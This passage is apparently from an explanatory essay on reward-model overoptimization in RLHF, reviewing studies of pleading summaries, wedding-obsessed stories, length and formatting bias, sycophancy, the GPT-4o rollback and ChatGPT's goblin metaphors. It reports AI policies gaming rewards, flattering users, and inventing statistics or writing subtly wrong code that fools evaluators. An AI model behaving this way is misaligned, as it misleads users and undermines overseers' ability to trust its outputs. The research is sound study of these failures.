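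Stiennon and colleagues didn't explain the template, but some tests of their reward models offer a clue. They built pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better and recorded how often a reward model scored it higher. For one test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts on r/tifu, a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so only 34.3% of the time, so it favored the version with the pointless question about two times out of three.

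On most of the other forums, the question would have made sense. More than half of the posts came from r/relationships, and less than 7% from r/tifu. Labelers who followed the instructions would favor a summary that included a request for advice whenever the post did. The smaller reward model may have learned that asking for help is good, without learning that this depends on the post. A policy trained against that reward model would be rewarded for ending every summary with a plea, and perhaps for adding to it until it reached "please help pls halp". If so, the exploit started from a sensible preference, which the reward model extended to posts that didn't ask for advice and to more pleading than any labeler had approved.

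This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested it directly by deleting "pls halp" from the samples and checking how far the score fell. The samples also came from a policy trained against an earlier version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, while the tests probably used the final version. The final version was trained on all of the earlier one's comparisons and more, so the earlier one probably also scored questions too highly, but models trained on overlapping data can make different mistakes.

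The larger model was worse at rejecting repetition. Given a choice between a post's title and the same title written twice, it preferred the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. A policy trained hard against the larger model might have produced summaries with less pleading but more repetition.

The rest of the template is harder to explain. The list of things that suffer may have resembled good coverage of the post, and labelers' ratings of coverage were closely correlated with their ratings of overall quality. The swearing might be an exaggerated imitation of a Reddit post's style. Stiennon and colleagues had removed the more profane summaries from the data that the reference model learned to imitate, so labelers probably saw few profane summaries, and the reward model had little chance to learn that labelers disliked them. "Postponees" and "thoghtwise"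 have no obvious explanation.

The same tests do help explain why the summaries stayed on topic. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's real title above the title of another post from the same forum 98.8% of the time, and an ordinary summary above one with the people's roles reversed 93.1% of the time. It had learned quite well to give irrelevant text low scores, at least for ordinary English, so a policy that ignored the post would probably have scored much lower.

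### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* also reports a story that Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the summarization project, told janus. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. The policy's continuations ended up describing a wedding party, whatever opening it was given.

The text apparently read well. The story usually moved toward the wedding in a way that made sense, although in at least one case the policy wrote a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party. The researchers had tried only openings from a collection of fiction. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the behavior further.

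The wedding party account is weaker evidence than the summaries. It is secondhand, and janus introduces it as "something like this" and gives no samples, scores or training settings. The broad outline is believable, since Christiano was in a position to know, but "whatever opening" shouldn't be read as a measured rate of 100%. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a similar reward without a KL penalty, and it did not stay fluent. If the wedding policy did stay fluent, its training probably either included a KL penalty or ended sooner.

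In a comment under the post, Christiano offered an explanation for why every opening led to a wedding. He wrote that the sentiment model was a weak predictor and probably had "much more confidence about weddings than other positive events". A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation however the story began.

His explanation depends on the difference between how happy an event is and how confident a classifier is that it is happy. Suppose a classifier gives a wedding scene a 99.9% probability of being positive, and gives 99% to a scene in which a patient recovers from cancer. Readers might find the recovery at least as joyful, but it contains words like "cancer" and "hospital", which also appear in sad passages. If the reward is the log odds that the text is positive, the wedding scores 6.9 and the recovery 4.6. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies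 the odds of the wedding over the recovery by exp(23), or about ten billion. The wedding would therefore be more likely than the recovery unless the opening made it ten billion times less likely. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small difference in confidence can decide the subject of almost every story. The classifier is still right that both scenes are positive, which is all the reward was meant to measure.

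The summarization reward model scored a summary together with its post, so a description of a broken fridge could score well only after a post about a broken fridge. A sentiment model that scores only the continuation gives it the same score whatever the opening. Christiano drew a similar contrast with models trained to do what a user asks, where different requests have different best answers. The opening still affects how the sentiment-trained policy gets to the wedding, because a KL penalty penalizes an abrupt change of subject more than a plausible transition.

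This may also explain the section break. janus suggested that it could be power-seeking in a technical sense, because ending the story removed the constraints of the earlier text and let the policy reach more possible endings. janus predicted that policies would do this more often when an opening offered no short, natural route to a wedding. The prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't require anything like power-seeking. Novels often contain section breaks followed by a new scene, so the reference model would already assign a fairly high probability to a wedding after a break. For a story set in a submarine, a break may be the most probable route to a wedding under the reference model.

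Repetition alone is poor evidence of overoptimization. janus first blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, a public OpenAI model, then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained it with RLHF. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that this model, trained to imitate highly rated samples, gave less varied output than models trained with RLHF. In the wedding case, there is reason to suspect the reward because the output kept returning to wedding parties, which a model of positive sentiment would score highly.

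The scoring method also didn't penalize the repetition. In the same comment, Christiano pointed out that people's preferences depend on what else the policy writes, while a reward model's score can't. A reader might enjoy the first story that ends in a wedding and be tired of them by the tenth, but the tenth gets the same score as the first.

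## Longer answers

The pleading summaries and the wedding parties came from training pushed too far, on purpose or by accident, but longer answers also appear in training runs that count as successes. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that longer summaries accounted for part of their policies' gains. Later teams also saw outputs get longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length.

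### How much of the gain was length

They trained policies with 7 billion parameters using PPO and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by human labelers. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations where a language model wrote both replies, and the reply that counts as worse came from a prompt asking for something like an unhelpful answer. Answers got longer on all three sets and more than doubled in length on WebGPT.

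To separate the effect of length from other effects of training, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the average scores within each bin. If training had improved the content, an answer of about 110 tokens should score higher after training than an answer of that length did before. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers, to estimate the part of the gain that length couldn't explain. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but the average rise within bins was 0.02, or about 2% of the total.

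The 2% figure is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. A second run with three times the KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens, which made the comparison fairer, and the figure rose to 15%. On Stack, about half of the gain was unrelated to length. The reference model's answers there were already close to the 256-token limit, so the policy couldn't gain much by writing more.

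### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of half the target length gets 0.5, whatever its content. Training still included the KL penalty. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the resulting answers with the reference model's on 500 questions per dataset. A win rate of 50% in the table below means no improvement.

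| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

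A reward that ignored content did about as well as a trained reward model. The longest-of-eight results count against the explanation that the AI judges simply favored long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples from the reference model was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet it barely beat an ordinary sample or lost to it. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty from length-only training, answers on those two datasets became even longer and the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more description.

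Only a little of the added length therefore seems to have been useful. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, 18 more than the reference model. Ordinary PPO averaged 230 tokens and won just two percentage points more often than the length-only policy.

### From a slight skew to a strong habit

WebGPT's labelers chose the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a reward model learned only this preference from the comparisons and scored the longer of two answers 0.23 higher. With the KL penalty that Singhal and colleagues used, β = 0.04, and a reference model equally likely to write either answer, the best policy writes the longer one exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300, times as often. Real training stops short of the best policy but moves toward it, so a weak preference for length among labelers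 can produce a policy that rarely writes short answers.

A reward model could avoid this by learning what else made answers better. The WebGPT reward model learned little of that, and it predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not much better than always guessing the longer one. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between its score and length averaged 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual comparisons over several passes of training. For most of them, the reward model never developed a clear preference. Where it did, it usually favored the longer answer, including in most of the comparisons it got confidently wrong. They concluded that the model had learned to favor longer answers from a small number of easy examples in which the longer answer was better, and then applied that rule everywhere.

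On WebGPT, removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated most of the correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the same change only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in wins can't be the whole cause.

PPO doesn't seem to be the cause either. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. When the comparisons were about harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the best reply, the reward model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not make answers longer.

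### Growth up to the limit

These runs all had a KL penalty. When Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) removed it from a run on the Reddit summarization task in *Loose lips sink ships*, the average summary was more than four times as long as with the penalty (220 against 51, in units they don't state). GPT-4, as judge, gave the long summaries a win rate of 42% and the short ones 58%.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. Without a KL penalty, the average answer approached the 512-token maximum they had set for the policy. Answers stayed shorter with the penalty. The cap seems to have set the length of the unpenalized answers, since nothing in the reward stopped them from growing.

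Their work also provides some direct evidence about off-distribution text. They trained each proxy to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score responses, and flagged any response containing a token that the proxy gave almost no probability. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving unflagged responses and on only 58% of those involving flagged ones. The share of flagged responses grew as training went on.

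In a separate experiment, GPT-4o compared answers from a model trained with unpenalized PPO with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51% of comparisons after 79 training steps and 47% after 158, although its reward-model score kept rising. The drop below the starting model gives the smiley-face argument only weak support, because it is small and answers that win 47% of comparisons are far from worthless.

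### What the extra words contain

The researchers in these studies did not sort the added text into types, but Singhal and colleagues print nine questions, each with an answer from before training and one from after. Some of the additions are useful detail. One question was whether making Italian ice requires an ice shaver. The reference model's answer was that one was recommended, and the trained policy's answer added that a blender or food processor would also work. The trained policy's list of Sesame Street characters also had several more names than the reference model's.

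Some of the added text is restatement or filler. An answer about the benefits of spas mentions relaxation and stress relief, describes how treatments help people unwind, then says that this reduces stress. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the reference model gave one reason, muscle memory. The trained policy gave a similar reason, then added discomfort, the danger of falling, personal choice and medical conditions. It concluded that it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort", which doesn't fit its first reason.

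The added text also contains new mistakes. One user asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, and got an answer about Android. Another asked how men and women speak differently in Korean. The trained policy wrote at length about tone, pitch and vowels, barely addressed the question, and stopped in the middle of a sentence. Each extra claim gives a weak model another chance to be wrong, and the reward model apparently didn't penalize these errors enough to discourage them.

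The reference model's answers weren't always better. Its reply about Symbian consisted of three links, and it missed a multiple-choice question about magnets that the trained policy got right. The trained policy then spent most of its answer going through the wrong options.

All nine long answers are recognizable, and most have some value. Their content depends on the prompt, though the models write more whatever the prompt is. The answers resemble the padded stain-removal answer. Their readability is only weak evidence about what text would maximize the reward, because the models were trained with a KL penalty.

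### When the longer answer is better

Not all growth in length is an exploit. On Stack, people gave the longer answer more upvotes in 59.6% of comparisons. This makes sense for technical questions, since an answer with working code and an explanation has to be longer than one that names a function. Picking the longest of eight samples also helped on Stack, with a win rate of 57%, but made no reliable difference on the other two datasets. The judges in that test were AI models, which may have their own bias toward length. Still, a reward model that ignored length entirely would probably lose some information about quality.

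Length can also mislead a reward model on the same dataset. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons by length, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. That policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than even the reference model's. The AI judges preferred them to the 257-token answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. If the judges were biased toward longer answers, the true advantage was larger. The comparisons evidently contained other signs of a good answer that the original reward model had underused.

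Shen and colleagues obtained a similar result with human judges. They trained two models together to predict people's choices. One was small and received noisy input, so it could learn little beyond length. The other was a full-sized reward model, which could then rely less on length. They used only the full-sized model to train the policy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 57% counting ties as half, even though the answers were about 15% shorter. The human test was small, and the method may have changed more about the answers than their length.

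Length bias therefore seems to come mostly from people's mild and often sensible preference for fuller answers, which the reward model also applies to questions that don't need them and to lengths that people don't prefer.

### Length in current reward models

Developers now curate comparisons to remove the preference for length, and the correlation between score and length has become much weaker. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 in magnitude, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. These figures are only roughly comparable because the prompts and answers differed.

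The remaining bias can favor either long answers or short ones. Fein and colleagues took school math problems and collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each, both under 200 words on average. They then had a language model rewrite the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would pick the right answer equally often whether it was short or long. The oldest of the five did no better than chance when the right answer was short but often chose it when it was long, so it was rewarding length. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the right one was long. A small penalty for needless words seems reasonable, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness.

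### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

One reply to the smiley-face argument is that developers can correct a reward model once they notice what it overrates. Length is a good test of this reply because it is easy to notice and measure. Singhal and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length during PPO, but on WebGPT and Stack the policy then failed to improve its reward.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, got a length penalty to work and measured what else changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against one of the leading reward models from the other study, subtracting zero, four or eight points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. At the highest penalty:

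- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change.

Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Expressions of doubt make an answer longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy that drops them reduces its penalty and tends to raise its score. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which was much larger. A policy penalized for every token may also leave out text that would have helped it reach the right answer.

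A simple version of their mathematics shows when a correction will backfire. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. Measure each feature so that its standard deviation among the reference model's answers is 1, and assume that the features are normally distributed. Training with a KL penalty then shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score removes that feature's covariance with length. The correction therefore changes average quality by

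−ρ / β

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality among the reference model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be worse, the correction improves quality. If they tend to be better, the same correction lowers it. Confidence follows the same rule, so it rises if longer answers tend to be less confident.

The outcome thus depends on the reference model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues used this to prove that no benchmark based on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes each response's true quality. They constructed four reference models for which the same correction gives identical benchmark results but different outcomes after training. Testing the trained policies' responses can distinguish the outcomes, provided the testers also measure the other features that might have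 changed.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training a policy depends on how answers to the same prompt compare, and there all four newer reward models ended up scoring shorter answers higher. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. When the corrected scores were used to select answers, quality improved in some cases and fell in others.

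Correction may still work. The balanced Stack comparisons produced shorter and better answers, and Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal activations, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. But Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve found that responses improved after optimization but didn't check a stated set of other biases.

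## Lists, bold text, hedges and flattery

Several habits of style raise reward-model scores, including overconfidence, lists, bold text, exclamation marks, jargon, vague claims and praise for the user. Their individual effects are hard to measure because they tend to occur together. An answer with a list is usually longer and more thorough, so a high score doesn't show that the list helped.

### Answers that differ in one feature

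Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. Four reward models and three LLM judges (general language models prompted to grade answers) judged the same pairs.

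Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it at a similar rate. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of pairs. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, since two judges who each independently picked the list 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs. Still, the reward models seem to have predicted people's taste for lists correctly. But a policy can exploit this preference by putting every answer in a list, because the tenth list scores as well as the first, just as the tenth wedding story did.

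The reward models' preferences differed most from people's on vagueness and jargon. On both, they differed from the majority's choice more than half the time, which is worse than chance. One vague answer in the paper reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." In the specific version, exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Most of the questions in the vagueness test came from a set about language-processing research, where specifics matter, so the gap may be smaller for casual questions.

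The reward models' training data may explain the jargon result. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so jargon probably accompanied good answers. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the jargon, the reward models favored it much more than people did, so the models had apparently learned to reward the terms themselves.

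Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favored more often than people did.

### Paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text

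Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used a cruder method that covers other kinds of formatting. They sorted pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by whether the better answer had more or less of a given feature than the worse one. If the two groups are equally difficult, a reward model that ignores formatting should be about equally accurate on both.

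| Accuracy when the better answer has more / less of the feature | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks | 93% / 91% | 93% / 76% | 98% / 94% |
| Exclamation marks | 94% / 86% | 91% / 71% | 98% / 91% |
| Bold text | 94% / 100% | 94% / 67% | 98% / 67% |

The bold-text row is unreliable. Its figures for answers with less bold text are all 67% or 100%, which suggests they may come from as few as three pairs.

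The other gaps may partly reflect length, since answers with more paragraphs are usually longer. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from FsfairX's scores, the gap for paragraph breaks shrank from 18 points to 5, but the gap for exclamation marks shrank only from 20 to 14. Length therefore seems to explain most of the gap for paragraph breaks but much less of the gap for exclamation marks.

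They also tested the reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The accuracy of INF, which led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2025, fell from 93% when style favored the right answer to 52%, barely better than chance, when it favored the wrong one.

For example, FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", puts key phrases in bold and attributes the change to a nonexistent "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. The false answer scored 0.016 higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 50.4% chance that a person would prefer it. Its formatting and extra length had raised its score about as much as the falsehood had lowered it.

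### How vagueness and overconfidence can both pay

Reward models can favor both vague answers and overconfident ones. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to expressions of doubt by giving them the same answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge only to the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9 to 31 points.

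Preferring direct answers makes sense when they are right, but one of the leading reward models also preferred them when they were wrong. It preferred the direct version of a correct answer on 99.7% of the exam questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it couldn't. When the answer was wrong, it preferred the hedged version only 2.4% of the time. The other reward models mostly leaned the same way, although one usually preferred hedged wrong answers on a set of trivia-style questions. Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pairs. Their standard was that a wrong answer is better with a warning than without one.

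Vagueness and confidence raise reward for different reasons. A vague claim is hard to prove wrong, so a labeler looking for mistakes will find fewer. Expressing doubt leaves the claim in place and adds a visible sign of weakness. Suppose a specific claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, the labeler notices half of all errors, and each noticed error lowers the score by two points. Being specific then lowers the score by 0.3 points on average, so a policy gains by being vague unless specific detail adds more than 0.3 points. Adding "I'm not sure" helps only if it makes the labeler more forgiving of errors. If labelers mark down doubt whether or not the answer is right, the policy does best by writing vague claims in a confident tone.

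Training can also make a policy's confidence less informative. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence rose as trivia accuracy fell. Before the penalty, a randomly chosen right answer had a 72% chance of being stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At the highest penalty, the chance was 65%. Uninformative confidence would give 50%.

Some expressions of doubt may raise the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which describes a method for finding features that reward models favor, reports six candidate exploits in one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. The candidates came from only 50 pairs of answers. If the finding about quantified uncertainty holds more widely, a policy could earn a higher score by replacing "I'm not sure" with an invented percentage.

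### Praise and agreement

For the sycophancy pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but the LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Although the reward models' overall rate was close to people's, they differed from the human majority on 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

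These pairs mix praise for the user with agreement. Fein and colleagues isolated agreement by adding the user's guess to a factual question. They counted only questions the reward model got right without the guess. When the user guessed wrong, the five reward models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

This bias toward agreement was harder to remove than the bias against doubt. The method that Fein and colleagues had used against length bias also reduced the average penalty for hedging to about zero, but when used against agreement bias, it sometimes did more harm than good. On math questions, one reward model's acceptance of users' wrong guesses rose from 76% to 89%. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct guesses fell from 96% to 28%. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so a reward model can't simply ignore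 agreement as it could ignore exclamation marks.

The high rates for LLM judges matter because developers increasingly use such judges in training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested whether a judge's instructions could teach flattery. They searched a large catalog of values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasis had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppression. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can encourage flattery, not that they usually do.

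Correcting for length might also encourage models to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be at fault. After accounting for differences between models and prompts, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favor them. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the researchers' own runs with a length penalty.

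### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

If people prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model that favors agreement has predicted them correctly, and the flaw is in their preferences. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the first detailed evidence of this preference. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and used GPT-4 to label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. A statistical model given only these labels predicted the crowdworkers' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance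 of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with the mistaken user and used a reward model to select the most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, scored the selected reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement, because an unexplained correction isn't very helpful. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the selected reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

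Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were judging someone else's conversation, so when they chose the reply that agreed with the misconception, they probably found it convincing rather than flattering.

Selecting replies with the Claude 2 reward model produced less sycophancy when Sharma and colleagues opened the conversation with a request for truthful answers. The model apparently had information about the truth that its scores did not fully reflect without this request, so it had some of the understanding that Legg expected of an intelligent machine.

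Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate warranted agreement with users from unwarranted agreement. They used an automated grader to rate how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. The grader matched the majority view of human labelers on 92% of test items. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

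In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where agreement was warranted, such as when the user had stated a correct fact, but it also appeared in some cases where agreement was unwarranted. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but lost slightly more often in Community Alignment.

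Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right, since the preference for flattery depends on who is judging and what they are asked to judge. But a weak preference can still have a large effect once a policy trains on it, as happened with the preference for length.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model came in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

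The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision.

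The users in the trial were in effect new judges of the new responses, and they approved. This suggests a weakness in their preferences rather than a mistake by a reward model. However, people may like flattery in a few conversations and tire of it later. After monitoring the full release and user feedback for two days, OpenAI decided that the model wasn't behaving as it had intended.

Flattery can also increase without further training. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. So not all the flattery users see is evidence about a reward model.

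### Convincing but wrong answers

A wrong answer can also please people if they don't notice the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

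Wen and colleagues trained one reading policy against a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The results of those tests matched one evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another evaluator's did.

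| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely improved. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by guessing.

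The trained reading policies supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. The untrained policy also made things up, but often irrelevantly, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming policy wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained policy's program passed 58% of the full set, but it was easier to read and easier to recognize as wrong.

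The evaluators remained careful. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the misleading answers probably came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

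The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, and the experiment used small models that are now old. But newer policies can behave similarly. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, some invented details about nonexistent studies and laws.

A persuasive wrong answer, such as confident advice to use a stain-removal method that doesn't work, is readable and specific to its question but worthless to the user. Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers harder to catch, but did not find that it made them more common. Their result therefore supports the worry about human judgment more than the claim that strong optimization destroys quality.

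### When the reader finds out

A reader who learns that the answer about autumn leaves is false has no reason to value its bold text and exclamation marks. Developers can also correct for these features once they know to look for them, because they can count exclamation marks without knowing whether an answer is true.

An invented statistic would also lose its appeal if the reader knew it was invented, but the reader may not notice. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were looking for errors and earned more for finding them, yet they accepted about two-thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers in the reading task. Developers who check their model by reading a few samples could make the same mistake.

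Flattery may not depend on concealment. The praise in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs was in plain view, and people still chose the flattering answer about half the time. Nobody pointed out the flattery and asked them to choose again. Some might have changed their minds if they had been asked, but others might have enjoyed the praise.

Yudkowsky's reply to Legg mentions cocaine and arguments with unnoticed flaws. Flattery is a mild version of the cocaine, and the invented statistics are an example of such arguments.

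## Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to use more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and a few other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for playful writing. Readers can often spot padding or flattery in a single answer, but one goblin metaphor looks ordinary, so the habit shows only when someone counts the word across many answers.

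### Tracing the word to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

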